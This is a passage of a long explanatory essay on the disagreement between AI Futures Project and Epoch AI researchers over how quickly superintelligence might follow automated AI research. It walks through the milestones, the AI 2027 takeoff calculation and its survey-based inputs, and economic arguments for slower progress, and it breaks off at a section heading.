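# The AI Futures Project and Epoch AI researchers on how fast superintelligence could follow automated AI research

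## The two groups and the question between them

The AI Futures Project and Epoch AI are research organisations that forecast the progress of artificial intelligence. People at both take seriously the prospect that AI will one day do the work of AI researchers. They disagree about what would follow, particularly how long it would then take to reach superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasters call this interval takeoff, and part of the dispute is about which point to count as its start. Members of the AI Futures Project think a year could be enough. Several current and former Epoch researchers expect progress to be held back by a shortage of computing power or data, the growing difficulty of research, or the slowness of the physical world.

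### The people

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit whose first major release, on 3 April 2025, was *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that describes the following few years almost month by month. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its own AI systems to speed up its research. OpenBrain's AIs begin 2027 able to do most of a research engineer's job and end the year better than all humans at all tasks. Kokotajlo and his colleagues gave this pace as roughly their median guess, and thought one up to about five times slower or faster was plausible.

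Daniel Kokotajlo, the executive director of the AI Futures Project, had earlier worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. The project's *About Us* page lists Eli Lifland, who specialises in forecasting AI capabilities, along with Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite the text, and Brendan Halstead became a co-author of the later models. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but their median estimates were later and not all the same. In a comment under a post by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo said his median at the time was 2028 and Lifland's was the early 2030s.

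Epoch is older. A team of seven, including Jaime Sevilla and Tamay Besiroglu, founded it in 2022 to study trends in machine learning and to forecast AI that would affect society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Researchers who have worked there since include Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Phil Trammell. Much of what they write on this subject appears in Epoch AI's newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, which has a standing notice that posts reflect their authors' views and not necessarily those of Epoch as a whole.

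Three of the people who argued hardest against a fast takeoff left Epoch while the argument was still going on. Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett went to Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. TechCrunch reported its launch, on Thursday 17 April, in *Famed AI researcher launches controversial startup to replace all human workers everywhere* (2025). Fortune reported that Barnett had already left Epoch, while Besiroglu and Erdil would stay "for another month or so". So Erdil was still at Epoch on 26 April, though his departure was already public, when its newsletter published his long essay against short timelines, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025). The essay gave his own view, and he remarked in it that many others at Epoch expected much faster progress than he did. He and Besiroglu appear as co-founders of Mechanize in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI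 is still 30 years away*, from the same month.

### The milestones

*AI 2027* starts its takeoff from the superhuman coder. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the starting point to a somewhat weaker milestone, the Automated Coder, and spelled out the stages after it.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Matches, on its own, an AI company whose coders are all as good as its best one, each working 30 times faster and each present in 30 copies |
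| Automated Coder (AC) | Replaces the company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Does all AI research, with research taste equal to the top human researcher's |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Exceeds the company's top researcher by twice the gap between that researcher and the median one |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Equals or beats the leading human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work |
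| Superintelligence (ASI) | Exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Research taste is skill at choosing, designing and interpreting experiments. An Automated Coder doesn't need it, so a company could have one and still depend on human researchers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) test for an Automated Coder by asking whether the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. A company could prefer to fire its engineers even if they were still doing useful work. When the project's members write "AGI" in their forecasts, they mean TED-AI.

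Erdil has mostly forecast the full automation of remote work, meaning every job that people can do from home, which is closer to TED-AI than to the Automated Coder. He also put odds on a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates itself through better software alone while the stock of chips stays fixed. In his version, algorithmic progress runs ten times faster for at least a few consecutive months while the world's stock of AI computing power no more than doubles. He gave this about a 10% chance within ten years. Because this definition covers the speed of progress and not the level of ability reached, progress could meet it and then slow down well short of ASI.

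### Two uses of computing power

Both the AI Futures Model and GATE, a model of AI automation that Epoch published in March 2025, track progress by effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Training compute is the computing power used to train the final model. Software efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of that compute. If a company trains its next model with ten times the compute and methods that are three times as efficient, its effective compute grows thirtyfold.

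The formula is less firm than it looks, because saying that methods have become three times as efficient requires a definition of equal capability, and that depends on the test used. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges this and adds that the idea of training compute as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". The project's website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index by default, a score that Epoch compiles from many benchmarks, so both groups use the same measure of capability. The website calculates the score as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute. Lifland and his co-authors set the line so that the frontier stood at 161 points in August 2026 and was rising by 15 points a year.

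Experiment compute is the computing power that researchers use to find out which ideas work. The same chips can be used for training, experiments or running AI workers. Automating research gives a company a great deal more labour but no more chips. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 model, further improvements in coding matter less and less because the coders end up waiting for experiments. The project's earlier timelines model had counted only labour as an input to software progress. Adding experiment compute made its predicted date for the superhuman coder about a year later.

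### A year from what?

In a hypothetical timeline, a company reaches the Automated Coder in January 2029, the superhuman AI researcher in January 2030, TED-AI in July 2030 and superintelligence in January 2031. Takeoff lasts two years if measured from automated coding, one year from automated research and six months from TED-AI. A forecast of superintelligence a year after AI automates AI research would be right, but a forecast of a year after AI automates coding would put it in January 2030, when the AI has only just caught up with the best human researchers.

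The starting point differs even between *AI 2027* and the tabletop exercise that the AI Futures Project runs from it. *AI 2027* counts its year from the start of 2027, when an AI can mostly do a research engineer's job. In the exercise, a US company has just built a superhuman coder in April, which leaves only eight or nine months until the AIs surpass everyone. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance of superintelligence within one year of the Automated Coder and a 60% chance within three.

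### Speed and starting date

How fast takeoff goes is a separate question from when it begins. Ajeya Cotra, who has forecast AI timelines for years, suspects in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) that many people who are relaxed about AI now expect AGI within a few years but a slow takeoff, with a very long wait before AGI transforms the physical world. She finds "AGI" and "superintelligence" too vague to measure the wait between them. She instead supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year.

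The opposite combination, a late start and a fast takeoff, is just as coherent. Kokotajlo gave two reasons for it in the December 2025 post. If the milestones come late, vast amounts of compute will have accumulated by then, and the first methods to reach them will probably use compute inefficiently, leaving a lot to improve. In the model, however, early arrival tends to go with fast takeoff, partly because some of the same parameters govern the effect of automation before and after the coding milestone. Kokotajlo was not sure this part of the model was correct.

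Forecast dates can also differ because of assumptions about politics. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. Erdil's 2025 essay has no such condition.

### The exchanges

The two sides have mostly argued indirectly, publishing on the same questions, sometimes within days of each other, but seldom addressing one another by name. Two of the main figures, Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Erdil (then at Epoch), had argued directly before either Mechanize or *AI 2027* existed. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue from 2023, they and Cotra (then at the funder Open Philanthropy) each estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

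The main exchanges since March 2025 are these:

- 21 March 2025, parallel publication. Epoch announced GATE, with Erdil as first author, as the forum post *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away* (2025) records. Epoch also hosts a review of it by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt, in *Comments from Ryan*, set GATE beside simpler models, including one of Kokotajlo's, and thought it did better on how AI earnings would pay for new chip factories.
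- 28 March 2025, parallel publication. Erdil and Barnett discussed their differences over timelines on Epoch's own podcast, Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours*, six days before *AI 2027* came out. The transcript page, Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, now lists both as former employees.
- 3 April 2025, parallel publication. *AI 2027* appeared, and Kokotajlo and Alexander went through it month by month in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AI 2027* (2025) episode.
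- April 2025, parallel publication. Erdil and Besiroglu, now speaking for Mechanize, were guests on the same show, and its host, Dwarkesh Patel, presented their view as a totally different scenario from Kokotajlo's. Erdil told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected AI able to do literally everything a remote worker does around 2045. Besiroglu's guess was roughly five years sooner.
- 26 April 2025, direct reply in part. Erdil's essay, in Epoch's newsletter, names the authors of *AI 2027* among those he disagrees with. His reason is that he expects no substantial acceleration until AI has automated much of the economy.
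- 14 November 2025, parallel publication. Ho, at Epoch, and Parker Whitfill argued that the debate over a software intelligence explosion rests on shaky data and needs experiments. The piece is listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, and takes on the debate as a whole.
- 31 December 2025, direct reply in passing, with a comment thread. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Halstead and Alex Kastner compared their new model with GATE, and noted that GATE's creators do not claim it handles the period after full automation well. In the comments underneath, they debated with readers whether a trend in AI ability can shoot up to infinity.
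- 2 and 16 April 2026, parallel publications. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, brought their forecasts for the Automated Coder forward, because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Two weeks later Denain and Alexander Barry, writing for Epoch AI, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability.
- July 2026, parallel publications. On 7 July Denain and Ho, at Epoch, urged futurists to think harder about what it takes to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture a star's energy. Two days later the AI Futures Project released a policy scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. On 29 July Trammell argued for Epoch that even millions of virtual researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and putting it together again.
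- August 2026, parallel publications. Lifland discussed takeoff in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview from 3 August. The project's update of 16 August added the time it takes to train a model on new methods, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its simulations.
- November 2026, parallel publication. The project issued another timelines update, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, discussed on 18 November as one of two prominent reactions to a new report from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.
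- 27 November 2026, joint appearance. Kokotajlo and Erdil, who had left Epoch the year before, talked to each other on Patel's podcast.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) found that his guests agreed on far more than he had expected. Their main difference was over the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at about 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%, and neither regarded this as a huge gap. The probability depends on both when the explosion starts and how fast it proceeds, so someone could reach 20% by expecting a late start, or by expecting an early start and a slow takeoff. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. In April 2025, Erdil had put the chance of an acceleration from software alone at 10% over a whole decade. The 2026 question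 is broader because it doesn't limit the stock of chips, but 20% in little more than two years very likely reflects a large move towards Kokotajlo's view.

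## How AI 2027 gets from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year

The pace of *AI 2027* is based on a calculation short enough to do by hand. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assume that a company has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and estimate how long it would take the company to reach superintelligence. Their median is about a year, with very wide error margins.

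AI 2027 splits the path from automated coding to superintelligence into three steps, with two milestones in between: the superhuman AI researcher and the superintelligent AI researcher. For each step, it estimates how many years the company's human researchers would need without help from their new AI, and how many times faster the research goes with that help. Dividing the years by the speed-up gives the calendar time.

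On AXRP, Lifland illustrated the method with round numbers. If humans alone would need three years for a step, and AI makes their research five times faster, the step takes 0.6 years, or about seven months.

The division is valid only if both numbers describe the same stage of research. Ideas get harder to find as a field advances, so a team that works five times faster won't necessarily improve its AI five times faster than it did a few years earlier. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare AI-assisted researchers with unaided ones who face the same remaining problems, and they include the growing difficulty in their estimate of the human-only years. Lifland told AXRP that the team got this wrong in its separate forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive. The team had treated a doubling of research speed as a doubling of progress, without accounting for the easy ideas running out.

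The speed-up covers all research on AI software, including the time spent waiting for experiments to finish, but not hardware. The forecast assumes that the stock of chips stays fixed and that no model is trained with more computing power than the superhuman coder was, so all the progress has to come from better software. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose this simplification because a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while a better chip takes a long time to manufacture in quantity. They thought adding chips would only make a takeoff of under a year more likely.

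### The sum for each step

The speed-up grows during a step because the AI keeps improving. A superhuman coder makes research 5 times faster, and a superhuman AI researcher makes it 25 times faster. Humans alone would need 4 years to get from the first to the second. That would take 0.8 years at a constant speed-up of 5 and 0.16 years at a constant speed-up of 25, so with a growing speed-up it must take between 0.16 and 0.8 years.

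Kokotajlo and Lifland interpolate exponentially. If this means that the speed-up rises by the same percentage with each equal portion of the work, the calendar time is:

calendar years = human-only years × (1/a − 1/b) ÷ ln(b/a)

Here *a* is the speed-up at the start of the step, *b* is the speed-up at the end, and ln is the natural logarithm. For the first step, 1/5 − 1/25 is 0.16 and ln 5 is 1.61.

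| Step | Humans alone (median) | Speed-up, start to end | Sum | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4 × 0.16 ÷ 1.61 | 0.40 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 19 × 0.036 ÷ 2.30 | 0.30 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 95 × 0.0035 ÷ 2.08 | 0.16 years |

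The second and third results match the medians that Kokotajlo and Lifland published. Their figure for the first step is 0.3 rather than 0.4 because they allow a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher, in which case the step takes no time. Including that chance lowers the median human-only time to about 3.4 years and the calendar time to about 0.34 years.

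So 118 years of human research are done in less than one year. Each step would take humans about five times as long as the one before, which on its own would nearly stop progress. But the average speed-up grows by an even larger factor, from about 10 in the first step to 64 in the second and nearly 600 in the third, so the steps get shorter, producing the model's software intelligence explosion.

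The three median times add up to about ten months, but Kokotajlo and Lifland's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, 13 months after the start. Their median dates for the milestones on the way are July and November 2027. The total is longer because each step has a small chance of taking extremely long, and when estimates skewed this way are added together, the median of the total is usually higher than the sum of the medians. In the scenario itself, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. The team settled the scenario's dates before they stopped adjusting the forecast, and considered them nearly as plausible as the forecast's.

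### Where the speed-ups come from

The speed-up of 5 for the superhuman coder is a rough calculation from guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that writing code becomes about 100 times faster. Research as a whole gains much less, since people still have to wait for experiments, interpret them and decide what to try next. The gain comes from making better use of the chips:

- The company can give all its chips to its most important project for a while, since the coders have the next experiment ready as soon as the last one ends (1.5 to 3 times faster).
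- Researchers can redesign experiments to be smaller (1.2 to 2).
- AI can find bugs beforehand and stop failed runs early (1.2 to 2).
- Each experiment can test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5).
- Against this, the AIs are copies of each other and may have the same blind spots (0.8 to 1).

Multiplied together, these ranges give a central value of 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland cut to 5 and called "just a guess".

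For the superhuman AI researcher, they first extended the same list and got 417, which they thought was too high and gave little weight. This also casts doubt on the figure of 5, which came from the same method, as they acknowledged.

Their second method starts from a company whose human staff all work 30 times faster but whose chips stay the same. Informal polls about how much researchers would slow down with less computing power suggested that the company would keep about 22% of the gain, for a speed-up of about 7. (Their formula gives 26%, for a speed-up of nearly 8.) They then multiplied by 3 because there would be 30 times as many workers, and by 2.5 because every worker would be as good as the company's best. Finally, they cut the result roughly in half because a workforce of copies has less variety of thought, which left a speed-up of 26.

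The third method uses an earlier survey in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies were asked to imagine 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times faster. They estimated that progress would be 1.5 to 20 times faster, with an average of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average because it covered progress from hardware as well as software, then multiplied by the same 2.5 for quality. The result was 24, and they settled on 25.

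Both 24 and 26 include the factor of 2.5, so the closeness of the two figures is less reassuring than it looks. Kokotajlo and Lifland derived that factor from a survey of eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked these friends how much faster research at their company would go if everyone there were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a real company, with its mixture of talent, is halfway between these two cases, so they took the square root, which is 2.5.

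The larger speed-ups are also based on the same eight people's answers. They estimated that a company of top researchers would be 3.25 times as productive as one of median researchers, counting only research taste. The superintelligent AI researcher is by definition two gaps of this size above the best human. That makes it 3.25 × 3.25, or about 10 times, as productive as the superhuman AI researcher, and raises the speed-up from 25 to 250. For superintelligence, the same reasoning would have multiplied the speed-up by about 18. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected diminishing returns by then, so they used 8, which gives a speed-up of 2,000.

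A survey of only eight people provides some evidence of how much existing researchers differ, but it can't show whether the same differences continue for two more gaps beyond the best human who has ever done the job. Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolate because ability doesn't seem to level off towards the top of the human range, and it would be odd if the best living researchers happened to be at the limit.

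### Where the human-only years come from

The four-year estimate for the first step is based on a judgement about what a superhuman coder would still lack. Besides the 15% chance that it would lack nothing, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 25% chance that it would need only new training tasks, which humans could build in about two years. They gave a 30% chance that it would also need much more computing power for training, and another 30% chance that there would be a scientific problem to solve, such as AI learning too slowly from limited data. Each of these last two would take about five years. They argue that decades would be too long an estimate, because researchers overcame many similar barriers in the previous ten years, for example in AI that plays games.

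They derived the 19 years from a formula for diminishing returns, in which each doubling of all the research done so far improves the AI by a constant factor. They assumed that about 10 years' worth of research, at the 2025 rate, would have gone into AI by the time it matched the company's median researcher. It would take another 5 to match the best one. The total would then have grown from 10 to 15, or by a factor of 1.5. Since the next milestone is two gaps further on, the total must grow by 1.5 twice more:

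15 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 33.75, and 33.75 − 15 = 18.75 years

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the last step, from superhuman AI research to superiority in every cognitive field, in the same way. They guessed that it is about one and a half times as big as the previous step. The formula gives about 80 years when every guess is set to its central value. Their simulation, which draws from the whole range of each guess, has a median of 95 years.

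A lot depends on the 5-year gap between the median and the best researcher, for which their range was 1 to 25 years. If the gap were 10 years, the total would have to double twice, from 20 to 80, and the second step would need 60 human years instead of 19. Its calendar time would rise from 0.3 to 0.94 years. If the gap were 25 years, the step would need nearly 400 human years and about six calendar years.

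Lifland told AXRP that the method's biggest weakness is that it's "hard to know how to ask about the human-only years". Surveys could inform the speed-ups because researchers have some experience of working with good and bad colleagues, or with too few chips, but nobody has tried to improve a superhuman coder without being allowed to use it. Lifland said that Kokotajlo had some ideas about the numbers, and that he himself roughly extrapolated from them to the later milestones.

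Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked four professional forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, for estimates. The four put the first step at 0.55 years, and three of them put the second at a full year. Together that is about a year and a half, compared with 0.6 years for Kokotajlo and Lifland. The forecasters also thought humans alone would need 11.5 years for the second step, which is less than Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated, so they must have expected much less help from the AI.

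For the last step, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that an AI brilliant at AI research will need only modest further improvement to surpass people in everything else. A reader commenting under *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objected that they had argued far too little for an assumption so important to their conclusion. The forecast's team replied that the ability to pursue long projects should carry over between fields, and that an AI which learns from very little data could pick up the rest quickly. The team also conceded that the supplement hadn't justified the step thoroughly, because they "didn't get around to it".

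### Does the model assume the explosion?

Amdahl's law, the principle in the essay's title, is that the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much the whole can speed up. In the discussion, the essay's author gave the example of AI that is far better than people at most of the 200 activities in AI research but no help with ten of them. If those ten make up 1% of the work, research can never go more than 100 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already replied to this kind of argument in the forecast, arguing that if an AI chooses experiments that are twice as valuable, progress doubles even if the experiments are done no faster.

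Ryan Greenblatt instead argued that a superhuman AI researcher is, by definition, at least as good as the best humans at the whole job, so an AI with ten activities left over hasn't reached the milestone. He thought the essay's author mostly disagreed with the human-only years and could accept much of the rest, and the author agreed, at least on the narrow technical point. The logic seems right to me, but it makes the forecast depend even more on the human-only years. They were already the least certain numbers, and now they have to include the time it takes to remove every last weakness.

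A more general objection is that the model assumes the intelligence explosion it predicts. One of the forecast's authors, very probably Lifland, answered this in a LessWrong comment replying to a sceptic outside Epoch, probably the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist. According to another participant in the debate, nostalgebraist thought that anyone who doubted a near-term intelligence explosion before seeing the model would still doubt it afterwards.

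The writer replied that a substantial share of the simulations contain no intelligence explosion, and that the 90th percentile for superintelligence falls after 2100. Sceptics could also enter their own numbers and get a probability below 50%. He had some sympathy for people who reject the whole framework and not just its settings, because he felt similarly about Epoch's GATE.

The reply correctly describes what the program can produce. A 90th percentile after 2100 means that in at least a tenth of the runs, software alone doesn't produce superintelligence this century. Some readers missed this because the published chart seems to drop to zero around 2032, but the curve continues long after that at less than 1% a year.

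However, Kokotajlo and Lifland list uncertainty about the speed-ups among the things they had no time to model, so every run uses 5, 25, 250 and 2,000. A run is therefore slow only when the remaining research would take humans a very long time, such as centuries. The runs leave out a possibility that many sceptics have in mind, that a superintelligent AI researcher short of chips for its experiments would make research only 30 times faster. If the speed-up instead rose to 25 and stayed there, the last two steps would take 0.76 and 3.8 years, and the whole takeoff about five. If it never rose above 5, the 118 human years of research would take almost 24 years.

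The date after 2100 is also weaker evidence of open-mindedness than it seems. The 90th percentile for the superintelligent AI researcher is 2034, so the long delay comes almost entirely from the final step, where the 90th percentile for human-only years is one million. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this was probably too high. It results from putting wide guesses through a formula that magnifies them, rather than from a considered view that software progress has a one-in-ten chance of stalling permanently.

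Inviting readers to enter other numbers also does little to support the forecast. It shows that the structure is flexible, but that means the explosion depends on the inputs. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's central case, a 50% increase in total research makes AI about five times as useful for further research. Anyone who accepts that assumption has already accepted most of what an explosion requires, and the calculation adds only how long it would take. Apart from a few small surveys and the authors' judgement, there is little to persuade a sceptic that the assumption is right.

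So the model can produce outcomes other than an explosion, but it isn't independent evidence that an explosion will happen. Kokotajlo and Lifland nearly conceded this in December 2025, when they added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", which they considered unavoidable because there is so little evidence. That month the AI Futures Project replaced the model with one that lets the stock of chips grow and estimates from past progress how quickly research gets harder.

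## Whether automating AI research is enough, or much of the economy must be automated first

In the calculation behind *AI 2027*, everything happens inside one company and the rest of the economy plays no part. In spring 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu argued that AI would probably automate much of the economy before it could set off an explosion in research, or at about the same time. Their case has four premises:

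- Research contributes less to growth and new technology than people assume.
- Doing AI research takes nearly as wide a range of abilities as other work done at a computer.
- The abilities AI still lacks, such as carrying out a long plan competently, are the hard ones.
- AI gains such abilities through more computing power and through wide use in the real world.

They also expected automated researchers to run short of computing power for experiments, but that objection could hold even if all four premises were false.

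### Research as a share of growth

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have each described scientific research as one of the main ways AI will benefit the world. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay by Erdil and Barnett, responds to them, starting with the sources of past growth. Output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that privately funded research and development (R&D) contributed about 0.2 percentage points of this. Erdil and Barnett credit publicly funded research with about the same amount, for a total of roughly 20% of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more capital, such as machines and buildings. Much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and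 the spread of existing knowledge.

The essay then compares the effects of increasing labour and R&D. A 1% increase in labour raises US output by about 0.6%, and a 1% increase in R&D probably raises it by about a fifth as much. If these rates held for very large increases, ten times the labour would quadruple output, while ten times the research would raise it by only a third. Some economists assume that research causes all the growth that capital and labour don't explain. Erdil and Barnett consider this unsupported, but even if it were true, ten times the research would only double output.

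They add that the US spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour. They take this as another reason to automate ordinary work, but on the essay's own figures, broad automation is the better use of AI only once AI labour is plentiful. If there were enough AI workers to match 5% of the workforce, spreading them across the economy would raise output by about 3%. Putting them into research would double the research workforce and might eventually raise output by up to 9%, or somewhat less if laboratories and equipment didn't grow too.

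Erdil and Barnett argue that companies would pass up those gains because most of the benefit of a discovery goes to people other than the company that paid for it. AI companies should therefore find it more profitable to sell agents that do ordinary office work. The AI Futures Project expects companies to focus on coding and research anyway. In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, his and Kokotajlo's interview with Patel, Alexander said that the companies were working towards an intelligence explosion, partly on purpose and partly by accident. AI research also differs from other research in that a company that improves its own next model keeps much of the benefit. The company doesn't have to choose between research and revenue either, because it can sell a good coding agent and also use it in-house.

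The 20% figure therefore has little bearing on the speed of takeoff. It covers all kinds of research, in the amounts the country has actually done. Erdil and Barnett themselves accept that AI that automated all R&D and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

On the Epoch podcast of March 2025, Erdil and Barnett doubted that people with research jobs produce most new technology. Erdil argued that Newton and Leibniz developed calculus at around the same time because better astronomical data and the growing use of artillery had made everyone ask the same questions. A light bulb was useless in 1870 because homes had no electricity, and Edison grew rich largely by getting the necessary infrastructure built. Barnett gave more credit to the engineers and factory supervisors who make many small improvements that nobody writes about.

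Besiroglu made a similar point on the Dwarkesh Podcast, comparing talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance. In both interviews, Patel asked whether there was a historical case of rapid progress in which one input grew enormously while the others lagged. Kokotajlo, improvising, also chose the Industrial Revolution, when machines and buildings multiplied much faster than people. Erdil answered with the analogy of an army that has an excellent general but only 100 soldiers.

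Kokotajlo accepted much of this account of how technology develops. The superintelligences he describes also learn by doing, in many factories and laboratories at once, but much faster than people would. So this part of the argument is mostly about what happens after superintelligence exists. The need to learn by doing would delay superintelligence itself only if AI research depended on progress elsewhere.

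### What an AI researcher has to be able to do

Erdil and Barnett tested whether research is mostly abstract reasoning, which would let AI that reasons well automate it before most other jobs. Of the 14 tasks that O*NET, the US government's survey of occupations, lists for medical scientists, they judged that reasoning alone was enough for six, and for only one of the five most important. The other eight include handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. They also had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and it classified a large share as requiring either physical presence or skilled independent use of a computer.

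This is weak evidence about AI research, where experiments run on computers and don't involve handling tissue. O*NET doesn't have enough detail about AI research to answer the question either. Its most detailed entry on the subject is little more than a statement that AI engineers work with software, so Epoch AI has since proposed a separate task list.

Erdil made a better argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast, based on the tests that METR used to measure research ability. In one test, the AI must restore most of the performance of a model that has been partly scrambled. The task is compact and has a clear score, while a real researcher works in a huge body of code with vague instructions. Besiroglu added that researchers must judge which ideas will lead to others years later. A person who does well on the test is probably a good researcher, because people who have the difficult skill it measures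 usually have the ordinary ones too. An AI might have only the difficult skill. In his April essay, Erdil concluded that automating AI research shouldn't be much easier than automating remote work in general.

The AI Futures Project argues that takeoff can begin long before AI can do the whole job. Alexander told Patel that his team cared less about when AI would "mop up" the last human abilities than about when its coding would start to speed up the researchers. In the scenario, the automated coders of early 2027 still lack research taste and perhaps organisational skill. People and AIs fill these gaps faster than usual because the AIs do the routine work. Alexander suggested thinking of the scenario as a forecast for 2070 or 2100 in which the last 50 to 70 years all happen in 2027 and 2028. He could therefore accept much of what Erdil believes about the difficulty of research, as long as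 the speed-up is real.

Takeoff would be slower if the coders lacked more abilities. If a superhuman coder lacked 40 years' worth of abilities, rather than the four years' worth that *AI 2027*'s forecast assumes, the step to a superhuman AI researcher would take four years instead of about five months.

But the premise also implies that a later part of takeoff, from automated AI research to AGI, is faster. If an AI needs almost every skill of a remote worker before it can replace an AI researcher, then an AI that can replace one is already close to TED-AI, the AI Futures Project's standard for AGI. Erdil said much the same on the podcast. He thinks automated research will come long after automated coding but only shortly before AGI.

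Patel doubted that large numbers of AI researchers would help much. He argued that AI companies didn't seem to treat headcount as their main constraint, since only 20 to 30 people at a company might be working on the central algorithms. He cited the saying that Napoleon was worth 40,000 soldiers, and added that ten Napoleons wouldn't be worth 400,000. Erdil had used the same example on the Epoch podcast. Kokotajlo agreed but said his forecast already assumes steeply diminishing returns from extra minds. It relies more on AIs that think faster and choose better experiments.

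Patel also asked how a million copies would learn to work together, given how long humans took to develop companies and states. Alexander thought companies could train the AIs to cooperate, and compared them to social insects, which share their genes and so their goals. The AIs would also start with everything people have written about management. Kokotajlo allowed six to eight months for this in the scenario and accepted that it might take 18. When Patel suggested five years, Kokotajlo replied that for AIs thinking 50 times faster than people, this would be 250 years of experience. That is a good answer if the AIs can learn to organise by talking and planning, but a weaker one if they must wait to see whether a way of organising produces better research, because faster thinking doesn't make experiments run 50 times faster.

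### The missing abilities

Erdil and Besiroglu explain AI's uneven progress with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for computers, and vice versa. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine human movement and perception but almost no time to improve our ability at chess or mathematics, so machines should overtake people at chess before they do at movement or perception.

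On the podcast, Erdil suggested judging whether evolution has perfected an ability by how much people differ in it. Chess computers needed roughly a 100,000-fold increase in computing power and software efficiency to get from the level of an average club player to that of the world champion. Human brains differ far less than that in size and energy use, so evolution can't have optimised them for chess. When people are all about equally good at something, such as handling objects, it has probably been under strong selection and will be hard for AI to reproduce. Erdil thought this applied to common sense and agency, meaning the ability to pursue a goal and adapt when plans fail.

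He illustrated the gap with a puzzle. A folder holds numbered files, one of which contains a password. If any file is empty, so are all the files with lower numbers, and opening a file costs a dollar. The password has to be in the last file, but the reasoning models of the time opened files at random until they found it.

Examples like this go out of date quickly. Kokotajlo told Patel that people had repeatedly cited some limitation of language models as proof that the approach was doomed, and new models had overcome it a year or two later. When an AI can't do something, he first asks whether its training ever rewarded it for doing so. Erdil's reply, in effect, is that we can learn little about how many puzzles remain from the ones models have solved, because people keep finding new ones that are no harder for humans but that AI still can't solve.

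Besiroglu tried to estimate from past progress how long the remaining capabilities might take. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI had gained about one major capability every three years, first in games, then in language, and then in reasoning, coding and mathematics. Over the same period, the computing power used for the largest training runs had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten), or about three for each capability. He expected it to grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before spending on chips and energy took up a sizeable share of world output. At the past rate, that growth would produce one more capability, and he thought AI might still need several, including long-term coherence, agency and full use of images and sound.

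The method's result depends on how one divides abilities. Someone who counted reasoning, coding and mathematics separately would find faster progress, but would also have to divide up the missing abilities.

### Where Barnett and Erdil part ways

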